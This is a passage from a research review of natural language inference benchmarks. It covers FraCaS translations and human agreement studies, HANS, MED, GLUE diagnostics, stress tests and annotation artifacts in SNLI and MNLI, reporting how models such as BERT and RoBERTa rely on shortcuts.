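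Amblard and colleagues used French versions of all 342 problems that have a question. Their 18 participants were well educated, and half had training in logic or linguistics. For each problem, participants chose true, false or not enough information, then rated the problem's difficulty and how natural the French sounded. Seven people finished the whole set. Pairs of them gave the same answer 73% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.55.

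Participants gave unanimous answers on 149 of the 342 problems. They generally found the problems easy and the French natural, except in 40 cases. Sixteen of those 40 were ellipsis problems, including 12 of the 14 that combine missing words with pronouns, where readers must work out, for example, who claimed to have costed whose proposal. Some of these difficulties may come from the translation.

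On the 15 problems from Gothenburg, the French speakers mostly agreed with the suite where its answer was No. They disagreed with it on problem 212 and on several of the Don't know problems. One of those Don't know problems, 201, asks whether "a former successful university student" is a university student. The suite's answer is Don't know because he may still be a student but no longer a successful one. French has no direct equivalent of "successful" in that position, which makes the disagreement harder to interpret.

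The largest study, *Fine-grained Entailment* (Amanaki, Bernardy and colleagues, 2022), was in Greek. It collected 7,576 judgments on all 346 items, about 22 per item, from 175 participants, who were students at the University of Crete and people they knew. Participants agreed strongly with the suite where its answer was Yes or No, but they tended to choose Yes or No where its answer was Don't know. The 86 who said they had studied linguistics did not differ significantly from the 89 who had not. The suite's answers therefore do not seem to depend on a linguist's training, though the study did not include professional semanticists.

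Given these results, a model trained on crowd workers' judgments may have learned to answer Yes where a typical reader would, which FraCaS counts as an error if its own answer is Don't know. That is the suite's answer to 32 of the 73 quantifier problems. Learning from crowd workers would not explain errors on the No problems, where speakers agree with the suite, such as BERT's conclusion that Mickey, a small animal, is larger than Dumbo, a large one. None of the three studies reports how often people matched the suite on each topic, so there is no human score on quantifiers to compare with BERT's 64%.

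### Expert or typical judgment

Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues argue that a test of inference should be grounded in real data, not just in the "armchair intuitions of linguistic experts." A semantic theory is supposed to describe what speakers understand, so speakers' answers are evidence about whether the theory is right. On this view, disagreement is also worth recording. If 70% of people say that a conclusion follows, a test could record 70% instead of a single label.

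Chatzikyriakidis also helped make the case for experts. In *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems*, Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) point out that people reason by different standards in different settings. In ordinary conversation, "Three representatives are needed" usually means exactly three, while a lawyer would probably accept four. They wanted a test of the careful reasoning people do when they take time to check what follows.

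Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis checked whether existing data would be suitable, using 150 problems labeled Yes in the third PASCAL challenge. They gave each problem to three experts in logic or linguistics, and half of the 449 judgments expressed some doubt about the Yes. From the responses, they judged that 44 problems were sound, 64 needed an unstated premise, and 42 were wrong. In 12 of the 42, the hypothesis stated as fact something the text only reported as a claim. For example, one text reports a warning from the British Medical Association that mental health problems among children and adolescents are rising, and the hypothesis is that they are rising.

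Their other objection concerns world knowledge. Most people know that an atomic bomb was dropped on Hiroshima in 1945, so they would accept that hypothesis whatever the premise said. A system could also accept it without using the premise. This is a serious problem for a test of compositional meaning, which has to show that a system got its answer from the sentences.

But experts do not provide a single standard either. All three agreed in only 48% of the problems on whether there was any doubt. One text calls Philip Morris the group "that makes Marlboro," and the hypothesis is that Philip Morris owns the brand. All three experts noticed that the text doesn't state this, but two answered yes, provided that making the cigarettes implies owning the brand, and the third answered no because it does not.

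When Amanaki and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger set with master's students in linguistics, the students expressed doubt in only 30% of their judgments, according to the table of responses (one in five, according to the text). They suggest that students notice fewer gaps than senior researchers do. Expert judgments are also slow to collect, and Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis needed nearly six months for 150 problems.

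The strict standard is better for testing whether a system builds meaning from sentence structure, because it doesn't let outside knowledge determine the answer. A typical reader's answer can also reflect fatigue, as it may have with the four premises about Mickey and Dumbo, and a system should not imitate that. Speakers' judgments are still a useful check on the experts. Researchers could make FraCaS scores easier to interpret by reporting the Don't know problems separately, since speakers' answers most often differ from the suite's on those problems.

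### Translations and extensions

Together, MultiFraCaS, which CLASP hosts, and the French version repeat the same inferences in five languages besides English. The French version's five translators stayed close to the English wording even where the result was awkward, but some problems still did not carry over. In English, "Mary used her workstation" entails that Mary is female (problem 116). The French possessive agrees with the workstation, not its owner, so only the name Mary gives a clue.

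The Swedish version is shorter, at 305 problems, because it leaves out all 41 without a plain answer. It also has a fourth answer, because Swedish uses a separate word, "jo," to say yes to a negative question. Borin, in *SweFraCas 1.0*, corrected a machine translation by hand and often departed from the English.

According to Chatzikyriakidis and colleagues, the Japanese suite, JSeM, covers patterns that the original lacks, such as the relation between active and passive sentences, as well as constructions specific to Japanese. It also labels each problem by type of inference.

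Amanaki and colleagues added 428 problems to the Greek version, for a total of 774. The new problems depend on features of Greek such as its many uses of the word for "and," its negative expressions, and a word meaning "supposedly." For example, if Giorgos "supposedly" saw some people for the first time, we don't know whether he really did. The three answers are roughly equally common among the new problems, so always answering Yes would score only about 36% on them.

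Translating the suite adds few independent problems, since a model that fails an inference in English will often fail it in French too. Measuring a score near 64% to within five points either way takes about 350 independent problems, slightly more than the original suite contains across its nine groups.

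## Do larger tests confirm the failures of composition?

Larger tests mostly confirm the failures that FraCaS suggested. In 2018 and 2019, several research groups wrote or generated thousands of sentence pairs in which matching words between the two sentences leads to the wrong answer. Models trained on SNLI and MNLI often did no better on them than a program that ignores word order. Larger models fine-tuned on the same corpora later did much better on word order but still missed many items of other kinds.

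### Comparisons with the words rearranged

The most direct way to test composition is to keep the words of a sentence and change their order. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, generated about 44,000 pairs whose premises all have the form "X is more Y than Z." With the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man," the three types of pair are:

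| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman |
| More and less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man |

The two hypotheses in each row contain the same words. A system that ignores word order has to give both the same answer, so it cannot score above 50%.

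Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent, a sentence encoder that reads words in sequence, on SNLI. It scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set, but 50.4% on the same-word pairs, 50.4% on the "more and less" pairs and 45.2% on the "not" pairs. It usually answered entailment when the two sentences had the same words, and contradiction when they differed by a negation or by "more" and "less." Both patterns work on SNLI, where only 8.5% of the 1,000 pairs with the most shared words are contradictions, while 58% of the pairs with a negation are.

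InferSent used word order to some extent, but incorrectly. On the "not" pairs, it chose entailment more often when the correct label was contradiction than when it was entailment. The contradicted hypothesis mentions the woman and the man in the same order as the premise, while the entailed one reverses them.

When Dasgupta and colleagues retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, it got more than 99% of new comparison pairs right and kept its accuracy on SNLI. The network could therefore learn the rule. But the test pairs used the same few sentence patterns as the added training data, so the result does not show that InferSent could handle comparisons phrased in other ways.

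### HANS

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested a wider range of sentence structures. They suspected that models trained on MNLI had learned three heuristics, or rules of thumb:

| Heuristic | The premise entails... | Pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made up of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. |
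| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in its parse | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. |

The subsequence heuristic would also give the wrong answer to problem 022 of FraCaS, where the hypothesis is the premise without the final "on time". In MNLI's training set, however, the heuristics are usually right. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 that contradict it.

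Their test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), has 30,000 pairs. They wrote ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. Any noun in the core vocabulary can plausibly be the subject of any verb, so a model cannot reject "The doctor paid the actor" as unlikely. Each verb also appears at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in every construction HANS uses it in. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between contradiction and neutral was often unclear for these sentences.

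McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI: the Decomposable Attention model, ESIM, the parse-based SPINN and the smaller BERT. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with that of a program that always answers "entailment".

| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
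|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always entailment | – | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

The models behaved almost exactly as the heuristics predict. BERT's few successes came from particular templates. About half the time, it recognized that a clause after "if" or "unless" need not be true, and it correctly classified 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" → "The presidents saw the tourists." It misclassified every pair that swapped subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" → "The artist mentioned the senators."

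HANS is harder than MNLI for people too. Mechanical Turk workers got 76% of a HANS sample right, compared with the 92% other researchers had measured on MNLI. Three linguists got 97% on HANS. But the workers' accuracy was almost the same on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they were not relying on the heuristics.

The 30,000 pairs come from only 30 templates, so HANS, like FraCaS, contains many near-copies. Its size makes each template's score precise, but the whole set tests only 30 kinds of inference. Scores also vary between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. All 100 versions scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI's development set, but their scores on subject-object swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The first experiment's 0% on swaps was therefore at the bottom of BERT's range,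 and even the best run missed about a third of them.

### Training on HANS-like examples

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen also retrained the four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new pairs from the same templates as HANS, which made the training set about 8% larger. BERT and ESIM then scored 99% to 100% on every part of HANS, and BERT's accuracy on MNLI did not fall. The Decomposable Attention model, which has no access to word order, still classified only 26% of the non-entailed overlap pairs correctly.

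A model could do this by memorizing the templates, so the researchers retrained the models with some templates left out and tested them on those. BERT's results were mixed:

- It got 100% on subject-object swaps and 93% on pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor" → "The senator saw the actor," after scoring 0% and 1% without the extra data.
- It got 0% on "The senators were helped by the managers" → "The senators helped the managers." The extra data included passive sentences only with the opposite label. When McCoy and colleagues reversed the setup and left out the entailed passives instead, BERT got 0% on those.

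In the second case, BERT seems to have learned to associate passive premises with a label, without working out who helped whom.

The extra data also improved results on Dasgupta and colleagues' comparison pairs, which use different vocabulary from HANS and a construction it lacks. Accuracy on non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. For short sentences, at least, BERT had learned something more general than the templates.

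### Upward and downward inferences

HANS barely tests quantifiers, the largest group of problems in FraCaS. *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?* (Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Monotonicity Entailment Dataset (MED), whose 5,382 sentence pairs test whether models can identify when a more general or more specific phrase can replace another.

A program parsed ordinary English sentences and marked phrases as upward or downward monotone. Crowd workers then replaced a marked phrase with a more specific one, and the monotonicity of the position determined the label. For example, "Tom hardly ever listens to music" entails that he hardly ever listens to rock 'n' roll. Three other workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed with the computed label, about one in five. Where possible, they also swapped premise and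 hypothesis to make a second pair. These steps produced 4,068 pairs, and the other 1,314 came from linguistics publications, FraCaS and another test set.

MED has two labels, entailment and non-entailment. A model that treated every position as upward monotone, in effect reading "no" as "some," would do very well on the upward pairs and very badly on the downward ones. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column also includes 292 pairs with expressions such as "exactly one," where replacing a term with a more general or more specific one does not guarantee entailment.

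| Model | Training data | Upward (1,820) | Downward (3,270) | All (5,382) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority baseline | – | 65.5 | 63.3 | 50.4 |
| BiMPM, a word-matching network | SNLI | 53.5 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| Decomposable Attention | SNLI | 66.1 | 42.1 | 51.4 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 71.1 | 45.2 | 53.8 |
| KIM, which adds a database of word relations | SNLI | 78.8 | 30.3 | 48.0 |
| BERT | SNLI | 50.1 | 46.8 | 45.8 |
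| BERT | MNLI | 82.7 | 22.8 | 44.7 |
| BERT | MNLI and HELP | 76.0 | 70.3 | 71.6 |

BERT trained on MNLI comes closest to the all-upward pattern. Because there are only two labels, reversing all its answers on the downward pairs would have raised its accuracy on them from 23% to 77%. KIM has a similar imbalance, which suggests that knowing more word relations does not help when a model applies them in the wrong direction. The FraCaS group had warned about this mistake with "No-one danced" and "No-one moved."

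Yanaka and colleagues found 394 pairs that every model missed, and 148 of them involve "few." To see whether BERT understood the word, they deleted it or replaced it with "a few," which is upward monotone. Either change should affect the answer, but BERT's predictions stayed the same.

Yanaka and colleagues found only 77 downward inferences among MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs, so models had very few examples to learn from. To supply more, they added HELP to the training data, a set of about 36,000 automatically generated monotonicity pairs that they had described in *HELP* (2019). This raised BERT's accuracy on downward pairs from 22.8% to 70.3%, but lowered its accuracy on upward pairs by about seven points.

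Despite the overall gain, adding HELP introduced some new errors. In "Every cook who is not a tall man ran," the reversals from "every" and "not" cancel out, so the sentence entails "Every cook who is not a man ran." On the 240 pairs with a double reversal, adding HELP cut accuracy from 74.2% to 28.7%. A model that had learned to combine the effects of the two words should have improved or at least stayed level. BERT seems instead to have learned to predict downward inferences when a sentence contains words like these.

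In a related experiment, Yanaka and colleagues trained BERT on HELP pairs of only one direction. As the number of training pairs grew, BERT improved in that direction and got worse in the other. HELP raised accuracy less on pairs from linguistics publications (from 56.6% to 63.3%) than on crowdsourced pairs (from 40.9% to 74.3%).

Haruta and colleagues compared BERT with their logic-based system on 498 of the pairs from linguistics papers, choosing ones that need no world knowledge. BERT scored 56% when trained on MNLI and 54% with extra monotonicity data. Neither version did better than always giving the most common answer. They report that baseline as 60%, but by their own label counts it is 57% (283 of 498). In one pair that BERT missed, the premise is that more than five campers have had a sunburn or caught a cold, and the hypothesis is that more than five campers have caught a cold.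 The hypothesis does not follow, but a model that treats deleting words as safe would predict that it does.

The logic-based system scored 84%. It also had gaps, but its developers could identify them as missing rules for some quantifiers, including "less than" and "exactly."

### A diagnostic set modeled on FraCaS

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark of nine language tasks, includes a diagnostic set with categories based roughly on FraCaS. The FraCaS group wrote minimal sentences about invented companies, whereas Wang and colleagues took real sentences from news, Reddit posts, Wikipedia and academic papers. They edited each sentence slightly to make a pair and labeled the pair in both directions, which gave 1,100 examples. In one pair, the timing of a meeting "has not been set" in the first sentence and "has not been considered" in the second. The second sentence entails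 the first, but the first does not entail the second.

Because the labels are unbalanced, the scores use R3, a correlation measure that is 100 for perfect answers and about 0 for uninformed guessing. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample. The best model trained on MNLI, an LSTM with attention and pretrained word representations, scored 28, though its accuracy on MNLI was about 77%.

The model did well on universal quantifiers such as "all," scoring 85, though Wang and colleagues think that spotting the word "all" was often enough. It scored −3 on downward monotone items and −26 on items that often depend on the scope of a quantifier. On the downward items, the models with attention detected that a word had been deleted or replaced by a more general one, but treated this as evidence of entailment when the correct inference went in the opposite direction. This matches the pattern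 in MED, although the scores for single categories are much less certain. Yanaka and colleagues counted only 93 monotonicity examples in the set, and Wang and colleagues advise against comparing scores across categories.

### Several quantifiers in one sentence

Networks sometimes succeed on quantifiers. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, trained models from scratch on 500,000 generated sentence pairs, without SNLI or MNLI. Each sentence has a quantifier before its subject and another before its object, chosen from "every," "not every," "some" and "no," and it can also include negation, adjectives and an adverb. A theorem prover assigned the labels. None of the nouns, verbs or modifiers entails or excludes another, so the labels depend only on whether two words are the same and how the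 sentences combine them.

An LSTM and a tree-structured network each got about 96% of 10,000 new pairs right. But their errors were concentrated in pairs that are neutral only because their nouns, verbs or modifiers differ. On these, the LSTM scored 27% and the tree-structured network 31%. One such pair is "Every Swiss baker madly rubs some rock" and "Every wild baker sells some rock." The first sentence would entail the second if the only difference were the missing "madly". The models had learned the quantifiers, their order and the effect of negation, but often missed differences in the other words. Only a network that compared the two sentences phrase by phrase, in a fixed alignment designed for the task, got nearly every pair right.

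Those errors are the opposite of the ones in MED, where models trained on SNLI or MNLI ignore the effect of "no" on the words around it. Models trained on these artificial sentences learned that effect but neglected the ordinary words. Their success with quantifiers is evidence that the networks can learn this kind of inference if the training data require it.

Half a million random pairs may also give a model enough examples to do well without finding the general rule. *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues, 2019) presents harder versions whose training pairs contain little more than the information needed to solve the test. In the hardest version, a simple symbolic model could work out every test answer from the training set. The standard networks failed, and even a network designed for the task made errors.

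In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues later fine-tuned BERT on the hardest version. It scored 88.5%, compared with 80.2% for the task-specific network and 46.3% for an LSTM. They then tested whether BERT composes its answers as natural logic does, working from the relations between matching phrases to the relation between whole sentences. They ran BERT on one sentence pair, replaced some of its internal vectors with those it had computed for another pair, and checked whether the answer changed as the natural logic calculation predicts. BERT partly followed the calculation, and the LSTM did not. This is stronger evidence of composition than a test score, but it comes from a BERT trained on these artificial sentences and does not show that BERT learns the same procedure from MNLI.

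### Stress tests

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, started from the mistakes of an actual model. They examined 100 pairs that a leading sentence encoder had misclassified on MNLI. In 29, the main cause appeared to be many or few shared words, in 13 a negation, and in four a problem with numbers. They then wrote programs to generate large numbers of pairs of several kinds:

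- **Numbers.** If the premise says that Tim has 350 pounds of cement, a hypothesis might say that he has less than 750 pounds. There are 7,596 of these pairs, with all three labels.
- **Antonyms.** The hypothesis replaces one word of the premise with its opposite, as in loving and hating the Cinderella story. The correct label is contradiction.
- **Distractions.** The program adds a phrase that is always true, which should not change the answer. It adds "and true is true" or "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, or "and true is true" five times to the premise.
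- **Spelling.** The hypothesis contains a misspelled word.

They tested six sentence encoders trained on MNLI. The table gives the range of their accuracies in percent. The test pairs are based on genres in MNLI's training data, except in the numbers test, where the premises come from algebra problems. The table also includes a later RoBERTa model trained on MNLI, from *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021).

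| Test | Six sentence encoders, 2018 | RoBERTa, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged MNLI pairs | 64–74 | – |
| Numbers | 21–31 | 65 |
| Antonyms | 6–36 | 69 |
| "And true is true" in the hypothesis | 47–58 | 61 |
| "And false is not true" in the hypothesis | 40–52 | 59 |
| Long addition to the premise | 48–64 | 88 |
| Misspelled word | 51–68 | 87 |

The number test is the closest to FraCaS, and all six encoders scored below the 33% expected from random guessing. Naik and colleagues looked at the pairs that both the best and the worst encoder missed, and found that the models had wrongly answered entailment in 78% of them. The premise and hypothesis share most of their words in these pairs, so the errors fit the overlap heuristic. About 86% of the antonym errors were also wrong entailment answers, which fits the heuristic too, but a model might also fail on antonym pairs because it does not know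 that two words are opposites.

The distraction tests are weaker evidence about composition because people don't normally end sentences with "and true is true," and a model could fail because the sentence is odd. Human annotators still agreed with the original label on 91% of the sampled pairs with "and true is true" in the hypothesis. Adding "and false is not true" led the models to answer neutral more often, probably because the extra words reduced the share of words that the two sentences had in common. The models did not answer contradiction more often, although a simple rule about the word "not" would predict that.

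Naik and colleagues also added distractions to the training data. One LSTM encoder trained this way learned to ignore a particular phrase. It scored 68.9% on pairs with "and false is not true," close to its ordinary accuracy, but only 49.0% when the added phrase was "green is not red."

### Larger fine-tuned models

Researchers first ran most of these tests on BERT or older networks. Later models trained on MNLI did much better on HANS. The smaller BERT in the original experiment averaged about 55%, while *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports overall accuracies of 72% to 78% for the larger BERT and 80% to 82% for the large RoBERTa, depending on the training setup. Always answering entailment would score 50%, because the heuristics get half of the pairs in HANS right.

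The study that tested RoBERTa on the stress tests also tested it on HANS, where it got 99.7% of the entailed pairs right and 55.5% of the non-entailed pairs. Its overall accuracy was 95.6% on the lexical overlap pairs, 68.1% on the subsequence pairs and 69.2% on the constituent pairs. If it got nearly all the entailed pairs right for each heuristic, it must have got about 91% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right but fewer than 40% of the other two kinds. RoBERTa largely handled pairs that depend on who did what to whom, but it still tended to label a clause as entailed because it appeared intact in the premise.

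Pretraining seems to help by letting a model learn from rare examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that pretrained models such as BERT generalize from the few training pairs that contradict a shortcut. When there were too few of these pairs, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

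Other researchers kept the same models but changed the training, with smaller or less clear gains. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) reports that the large RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose from 75.7% to 78.7% with a version of MNLI designed to contain fewer shortcuts. But others reported 80% to 82% with ordinary training. In *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020), BERT was trained alongside a tiny model that had picked up the shortcuts, which was meant to steer BERT toward the pairs that the shortcuts get wrong. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 36% on non-entailed subsequence pairs and from 18% to 54% on non-entailed constituent pairs, but fell from about 99% to between 72% and 86% on the entailed pairs. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answering entailment less often.

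Models have also improved on monotonicity reasoning. *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021) describes a network that outperformed earlier models on MED. Because the network was designed for this kind of inference, its score is not evidence about what general models learn from SNLI or MNLI.

Scale alone did not remove the weaknesses. *LoNLI*, which tests 17 kinds of reasoning, found the large DeBERTa only marginally better than RoBERTa when both were trained on MNLI. Training RoBERTa on SNLI and two other datasets as well, one of them written to fool existing models, added just 2.9 points. The model remained weak on spatial and numerical reasoning, among other categories.

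*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) includes some of the largest models fine-tuned on SNLI. T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, scored 92.1% on SNLI and 74.4% on the negation items of GLUE's diagnostic set. A version with three billion parameters scored 74.7% on pronouns and other anaphora and 71.9% on conditionals. The large version of DeBERTa-v3, which scored 92.2% on SNLI, got 71.2% of the constituent pairs in HANS right. These are among the larger drops in the study and are not typical of every category. On SNLI, all three models were more accurate than the individual annotators had been.

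## Is the training data or the model at fault?

Experiments from 2018 to 2020 put most of the blame on the training data, but they also found that networks often learn something narrower than a general rule. A classifier trained on SNLI or MNLI could fail a FraCaS problem for three reasons:

- The corpora may reward shortcuts, so that a classifier can score well without working out how the parts of a sentence combine.
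- The corpora may use different labels and a different kind of language from FraCaS, so that a sensible answer by one standard is wrong by the other.
- The network may be unable to learn the pattern, whatever examples it receives.

### Guessing the label without the premise

Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so a program that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than the majority baseline. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested this by training a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier whose only features are a text's words and pairs of neighboring words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with an LSTM encoder. The table gives accuracy in percent.

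| Test data | Majority baseline | fastText, hypothesis only | LSTM encoder, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MNLI matched | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MNLI mismatched | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Both classifiers labeled about two thirds of SNLI correctly without seeing a premise, because the crowd workers, who had to invent three sentences per premise, developed habits. One SNLI premise describes a woman on a loading dock selling bamboo sticks to two men. The worker's entailment, "There are at least three people on a loading dock," leaves out the details. The neutral hypothesis adds that she is selling the sticks "to help provide for her family," and the contradiction inserts a "not."

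Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label by comparing how often the two occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

Some words in SNLI's hypotheses predict the label. "Outdoors," "animal" and "instrument" are associated with entailment, "tall," "sad" and "favorite" with neutral, and "nobody," "sleeping" and "cat" with contradiction. Sleeping rules out almost any activity in a photo, and many of the photos show dogs, so a worker can write a contradiction by mentioning a cat instead. Some of these word choices may come from the instructions, whose example described two dogs in a field as "animals outdoors" for entailment and added a stick for puppies to catch for neutral.

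Poliak and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that carry a given label. They counted 52 SNLI hypotheses with "Nobody," all of them contradictions, and 108 with "sleeping," 88% of them contradictions. A hypothesis's length is also a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the SNLI hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, probably because adding information makes a sentence longer.

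Bowman had checked SNLI for shortcuts of this kind in 2016, one pattern at a time, and concluded that none would help a model much. For example, only 1.4% of test hypotheses add a "not" that the premise lacks, and fewer than half of those are contradictions. Each pattern is rare, but a classifier can combine thousands of them.

### How much the clues inflate the scores

Gururangan and colleagues then split each test set in two, calling the pairs that fastText had labeled correctly from the hypothesis alone "easy" and the rest "hard." They trained three ordinary models on the full corpora and tested them on both parts. One of them, the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN), was among the best models of the time.

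| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MNLI matched, all | MNLI matched, easy | MNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

Accuracy was 20 to 30 points lower on the hard pairs, which is good evidence that the clues inflate the headline scores but weaker evidence that the models used nothing else. FastText scores zero on the hard pairs by definition, whereas ESIM got 71% of SNLI's hard pairs right, so ESIM must have used the premise. Some hard pairs may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to giveaway words.

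Words that predict a label in SNLI, such as "sleeping" and "cats," matter little for FraCaS, which doesn't mention sleep or cats. A related regularity matters more. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, such a hypothesis is an entailment about 96% of the time. The hypothesis of FraCaS problem 022, "No delegate finished the report," uses only words from its premise. It also contains "no," and Poliak and colleagues found that 84% of SNLI hypotheses with that word are labeled contradiction. The correct answer is Don't know, so a classifier that followed either regularity would get the problem wrong.

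### Where the clues come from

Poliak and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets, and the hypothesis-only model beat the majority baseline on six. Relative to the baseline, it gained most on SNLI and MNLI, the only two whose hypotheses people had written to fit a label. On SICK it scored 56.87%, the same as the majority baseline. It also gained nothing on MPE, a set of 10,000 problems built, like SNLI, from captions of Flickr photos. People labeled MPE's hypotheses but did not invent them, and its most predictive words predict the label far less reliably than SNLI's do. For instance, only 51% of the MPE hypotheses containing "sitting" are labeled contradiction.

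The comparison suggests that asking people to invent sentences creates the clues. Poliak adds in the later survey that the same procedure put stereotypes about gender, age and race into SNLI. But dataset size could also explain the difference. The four datasets on which the hypothesis-only model gained nothing are also the smallest, with 10,000 pairs or fewer, and a network may need more pairs than that to find subtle clues. Poliak and colleagues saw no clear trend by how the datasets were built. One of the largest gains, 21 points, came on a dataset that a program had converted from annotations made for another purpose. There the model could often guess from the noun alone, because experts are sentient and campaigns are not. A language system ought to have such knowledge about the world, but the model still did not use the premise.

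Deleting the easy pairs does not repair a corpus. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, which creates a new clue. Many easy pairs also illustrate real inferences, such as that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues therefore preferred balancing the clues across labels to eliminating them. The fault is in the mixture of pairs rather than in any single pair, and *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets to Improve Cross-dataset Generalization* (2019) likewise traces the pattern to a possible selection bias in how people prepared the datasets.

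### One scene or many possible worlds

Some FraCaS errors may not be errors by SNLI's standard. Problem 141, Bowman's example, pairs "John said Bill had hurt himself" with "Someone said John had been hurt." The two standards disagree on it for the following reasons:

1. In the premise, "himself" refers to Bill, so John reported an injury to Bill.
2. By the strict standard, the premise leaves open whether anyone, at any time, also said that John had been hurt. The hypothesis is true in some possible worlds and false in others, so the answer is Don't know.
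3. On SNLI's assumption of a shared scene, the "someone" who spoke is John, and the injury in the hypothesis is the one he reported. He said it happened to Bill, so the hypothesis is false and the label is contradiction.

A network that answers No here may have understood both sentences perfectly well.

This excuse covers only problems whose answer is Don't know. Assuming a shared scene adds information to the premise, which can turn a Don't know into a Yes or a No but cannot undo a conclusion that already follows. Of the 183 problems on which Bowman tested his networks, 60 have the answer Don't know, and his best network, the LSTM, missed 79. At least 19 of its errors were therefore on problems with the answer Yes or No, which the shared scene cannot explain.

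HANS and MED provide a second check because both merge neutral and contradiction into one label, so confusing the two can't lower a model's score. BERT trained on MNLI still got only 23% of MED's downward inferences right.

### Moving a model to another corpus

Differences in labeling have large effects when a model moves between corpora. The LSTM that scored 46.7% on SICK after training on SNLI labeled more of SICK's neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. When Bowman and colleagues continued its training on SICK's training set of about 4,500 pairs, it reached 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for the same network trained only on SICK. The LSTM had evidently learned something useful from SNLI, despite its low first score on SICK. How much of that was compositional is unclear, because SICK has shortcuts of its own. Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work in which negation and word overlap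 were highly predictive of its labels.

In *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018) repeated the exercise with six models but without further training on the new corpus. Two are sentence encoders (an LSTM that reads in both directions, and HBMP, a layered version of it), and two are the attention models ESIM and KIM. The last two, ESIM combined with the pretrained language model ELMo and the smaller version of BERT, also use pretraining on ordinary text. The table gives accuracy in percent.

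| Model | SNLI to SNLI | SNLI to MNLI | SNLI to SICK | MNLI to MNLI | MNLI to SNLI | MNLI to SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM encoder | 86.1 | 55.7 | 54.5 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 54.1 |
| HBMP | 86.6 | 56.3 | 53.1 | 73.2 | 65.3 | 54.1 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 59.2 | 54.3 | 76.8 | 66.4 | 47.9 |
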